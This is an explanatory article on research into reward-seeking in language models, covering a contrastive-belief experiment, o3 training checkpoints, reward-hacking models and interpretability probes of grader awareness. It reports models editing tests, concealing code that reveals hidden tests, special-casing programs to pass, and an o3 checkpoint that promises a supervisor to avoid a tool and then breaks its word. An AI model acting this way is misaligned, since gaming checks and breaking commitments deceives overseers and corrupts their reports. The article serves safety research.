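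An accurate self-description is not in itself evidence that a model has noticed a reward pattern. These models learned by imitating examples, so there was no reward for them to notice, and they described their own behaviour rather than which behaviour was rewarded. Someone pulling the alternating levers might correctly say "I switch every time" without realising that the reward also switches. A report would count as explicit noticing only if it described the source of the reward and the model could use the same knowledge when the situation changed.

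### Exploiting a reward without representing it

Reward hacking is largely another name for specification gaming. A fixed habit can produce it, so it doesn't prove that a model understands its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. If skipped tests don't count as failures, training rewards the habit, and the model never has to represent the grader. An older agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to go round in circles hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race, and its behaviour can be explained without assuming that it knew about scoring.

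Reward-seeking is different because it depends on what the model believes the grader rewards. The difference appears when that belief changes:

| Model | Believes skipped tests are accepted | Comes to believe skipped tests count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit of skipping | skips the tests | still skips them |
| Reward-seeker | skips the tests | repairs the program or looks for another trick |
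| Model that does what the user intends | repairs the program | repairs the program |

A reward-seeking model may never hack anything if it believes the grader rewards honest work. Metagaming differs from both reward-seeking and reward hacking, since a model can reason at length about its grader and then disregard what the grader rewards.

Some of the behaviour reported in language models is too flexible to be a single habit. In one of Højmark and colleagues' selected examples, an o3 checkpoint found a grading script in its working folder and added an unrelated piece of code because the script checked for it. When METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model concealed code that would reveal the hidden tests in its intermediate submissions. Both models collected information about the grader during the task, and the o3 checkpoint used it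 straight away. But they got this information by reading files or probing the system, so these cases don't show that a model can work out a reward pattern from the rewards themselves.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The test in the last column of the table requires changing what a model believes. Højmark and colleagues, from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, did this by training the model further on invented documents. Stating the preference in the prompt instead can go wrong. In one of their examples, a model wrote that it should side with the users because the graders would reward that, which makes a reward-seeker look like a model that cares about users.

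The main experiment used harmless choices of programming style. In Python, for instance, a programmer can build a list with an explicit loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. The procedure was as follows:

1. Another language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as training manuals, news articles and meeting transcripts, from an invented world in which OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher scores to comprehensions.
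2. It wrote an equal number in which a competing authority, such as the users, prefers loops.
3. The researchers trained one copy of the model on both sets.
4. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
5. Both copies then solved the same programming tasks, with no mention of the invented preferences, and the researchers counted how often each used comprehensions.

The measure is the difference between the two copies:

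grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops) − (rate when the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions)

The documents described only what each authority rewards or prefers, not how AI models behave, so the model could not have imitated behaviour it read about in them.

The competing authority is needed because a model can apply its beliefs about one party to another. If it learns only that the grader likes comprehensions, it may infer that users like them too and write them to please the users. In early trials, for example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law preferred comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and changed its style. When the two authorities disagree, the model cannot please both.

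Suppose a model uses comprehensions half the time, the grader's preference changes that rate by 20 points, and the users' preference changes it by 5. The first copy then uses comprehensions 50 + 20 − 5 = 65% of the time and the second 50 − 20 + 5 = 35%, so the gap is 30 points. If both preferences changed the rate by 20 points, the gap would be zero. The gap therefore measures how much more influence the grader has than the users. A model with a gap of zero might ignore the grader, or it might follow the grader and the users equally.

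For most comparisons, the researchers converted rates to log-odds (logits). An increase of one unit raises a rate of 50% to 73%, but a rate of 95% only to 98%. Without this conversion, a model that already uses a style nearly all the time could seem insensitive just because its rate has little room to rise.

### Models with known answers

A measure of hidden preferences has to be tested on models whose preferences are known. Højmark and colleagues made three such models from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights. They taught one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In the examples they used for each, the model acted for the chosen party and treated pleasing that party as its own aim.

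On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. For the model trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points. In three other sets of tasks, however, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers give several reasons, including that gpt-oss-120b had favoured the grader before this training and that the user-pleasing model had learned its role least well. That model had still moved towards users compared with the original model. Changes in the gap are therefore more reliable than its sign or size in a single model.

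A more independent check came from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The grader ran tests that the models could edit, and both learned to change the tests instead of solving the problem. Højmark and colleagues applied the same documents about programming style to these models and to their versions from before this training. On short Python tasks with comprehensions, the average grader gap rose from 33 points before the training to 86 after it for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This matches Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b adopted reward hacking more strongly than Kimi K2.5.

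A fixed habit of editing tests cannot explain this rise. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, and the measure counted only comprehensions and loops, so that habit alone would have left the gap unchanged. The training seems to have made the models more responsive to whatever they believed the grader wanted. But the comparison doesn't show that hacking was the cause, because ordinary reinforcement learning on programming tasks might have produced part of the effect. Separating the two would require a third version of the model, trained in the same way but on tests it couldn't edit.

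### The grader's growing influence on o3

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from the o3 run. They trained 36 copies of each, one for every combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in favour of the grader trended upwards during training against all three rivals (users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law), while the gaps between the rivals changed comparatively little. A general increase in obedience to any authority in the documents would not particularly explain why the grader gained on the others.

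They then replaced programming style with honesty. In half the new documents, the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other half, the two had swapped positions. The test was a programming task that the model could complete only with a restricted tool. To get the necessary access rights, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. These are the rates at which the model made the promise and then broke it:

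| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript picked out by the researchers, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader ran tests, that the tests would fail if it kept its word, and that it should therefore make the promise and break it. In Log Falsification, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

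The late checkpoint already broke its promise at a high rate before it read any of the documents. The belief that the grader rewards completing the task left that rate nearly unchanged, while the belief that the grader rewards honesty lowered it to 9%. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level, probably because both kept mentioning honesty. Comparing the two copies removes most of this shared effect if it is about equally strong in each.

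### Other explanations for the gap

The most serious alternative explanation is that the model came to remember the documents more often. Suppose a model does what the grader wants whenever it remembers the documents, and otherwise uses comprehensions half the time. If it remembers them on 20% of tasks, the two copies use comprehensions 60% and 40% of the time, a gap of 20 points. If it remembers them on 80% of tasks, the rates are 90% and 10%, a gap of 80 points, even though the model's preference for the grader hasn't changed. The flat comparisons between other authorities do not rule this out, because those gaps would stay at zero if the model had no preference among them.

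The documents' contents appeared more often in the reasoning of later o3 checkpoints. On the ten sets of tasks built around ethical conflicts, the share of answers that mentioned them rose from about 1% to 11% among those with the longest reasoning. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model had correctly recalled an authority's preference, and the average gap still grew. This is useful evidence, but few of the early checkpoint's answers met this condition. On each of the ten sets, at most 1.1% did, or about 20 of the 1,800 used for a typical point on the curve, and on several sets none did. Better recall probably explains part of the rise, but there are too few data to estimate how much.

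The effect also varied between tasks. The gap clearly grew against every rival on short Python tasks and the broken-promise task. On a set of moral dilemmas, it grew against European law but probably shrank against users. On standard programming exercises, the evidence was weak throughout. The researchers do not know why the results differed. They treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of task, which fits these results better than treating it as a single drive that operates everywhere.

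Højmark and colleagues estimated the probability that the average gap had grown as 1.000 to three decimal places. This estimate accounts for chance in the sampled answers but not in the document training, since each rate comes from a single trained copy. When they trained one copy five times with different selections of documents, its rate of comprehensions varied by four to six points. Any two selections shared more than 80% of their documents, so the true variation is probably larger. This variation is still unlikely to explain a gap of 78 points, but it could matter for the small changes on the harder tasks.

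Training on documents can also change more than a belief. After this training, the gpt-oss-120b reward hacker edited the test file in only 2% of attempts, no more often than the version without hacking training. But it still hacked in another way, passing an impossible test 39% of the time by writing a special case into its program, compared with 16% for the version without hacking training. The researchers did not compare the models before and after the document training on a broad range of unrelated questions, so they could have missed other side effects.

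More capable models may also recognise the documents as fake. The late o3 checkpoint rated the documents slightly less realistic than the early one did for every authority, on a 20-point scale. A search of the models' answers found no clear case of a model doubting its new beliefs. However, a model that suspected the documents were fake but didn't say so would pass both checks, so the method could become less reliable as models improve.

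The evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training comes from a single run of one family of models. Results from the two reward hackers are consistent with this, but Redwood had trained those models on tasks that encouraged cheating.

### Using a belief and discovering it

Of the tests of language models described so far, the contrastive experiment best meets the standard of causal dependence on a belief, because changing the model's belief about the grader changed its behaviour. But the researchers supplied that belief, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would have worked out from its rewards that a grader favoured comprehensions.

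A model isn't shown its scores during GRPO, so it would have to infer what the grader rewards from the task, its pretraining data, or changes in its own habits. The late checkpoint may have inferred from the look of a programming task that tests would decide its score. Its rate of broken promises before the documents were introduced is consistent with that explanation, but also with simply a habit of finishing tasks.

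Researchers could test for noticing directly by giving extra reward for double quotation marks, but only in functions that process lists, without telling the model. Once the model had learned to use them there, they could announce that the same preference now applied to functions that process numbers instead, without saying what the preference was. A model that had represented the rule could start using double quotation marks in those functions before receiving any further reward, while a model with only the habit would not know what to change.

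The nearest published experiment is in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, where Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained pairs of small models on everyday requests. One model in each pair reasoned in writing before it answered, and the other answered directly. A separate network scored only the final answer. The researchers compared how the two kinds of model exploited both a reward designed to be easy to exploit and the faults that arise naturally in such scoring networks. Models that answered directly relied on visible features such as bullet lists, while those that reasoned first used subtler methods, such as phrases that invite the reader to continue the conversation.

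This could mean that reasoning helps a model to identify what the scoring network scores highly, or that it changes which answers the model produces, and so which ones the reward can reinforce. Faster learning would also fit both explanations. Suppose a grader secretly rewards a certain word that a model uses in 1% of its answers. Only 15% of groups of 16 answers will contain the word. If reasoning happens to raise the word's initial frequency to 5%, 56% of groups will contain it, and the model will probably learn to exploit the reward much sooner without having noticed anything. Stronger evidence of noticing would be written reasoning that names the rewarded word before it becomes common in the model's answers.

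### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity as well as what it writes. Anthropic has published evidence of this kind in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and Højmark and colleagues summarise two of them. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the network's activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the monitor raises false alarms, because a monitor that wrongly flagged 5% of episodes would give the same figure even if the model were never aware of a grader.

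Probes of Claude Fable 5 showed that the model represented environments with easily exploited rewards differently from others, and that this difference grew during training. Anthropic then found a direction in the network's activity that corresponds to grader awareness and pushed the activity the opposite way. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation was helping the model earn reward.

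Other results make it less likely that general damage to the network caused the fall in reward. According to Anthropic, the intervention mainly reduced habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and it caused no marked increase in misaligned behaviour. The representation was also less active in ordinary use than in the relevant training environments, as expected if it tracked grading.

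Most of the awareness that Anthropic detected looked like a passive expectation that someone would grade the work, but in some cases the evidence suggested that the model was deliberately trying to satisfy the grader it had inferred. Anthropic could not confirm the finding with sparse autoencoders, another common method for separating a network's activity into recognisable concepts, and suggested that grader awareness may be too complex for its current autoencoders. These measurements show that a model can represent its grader and act on that representation without writing about it, but not whether the representation came from reward or from pretraining, or whether it includes the grader's specific scoring rule.
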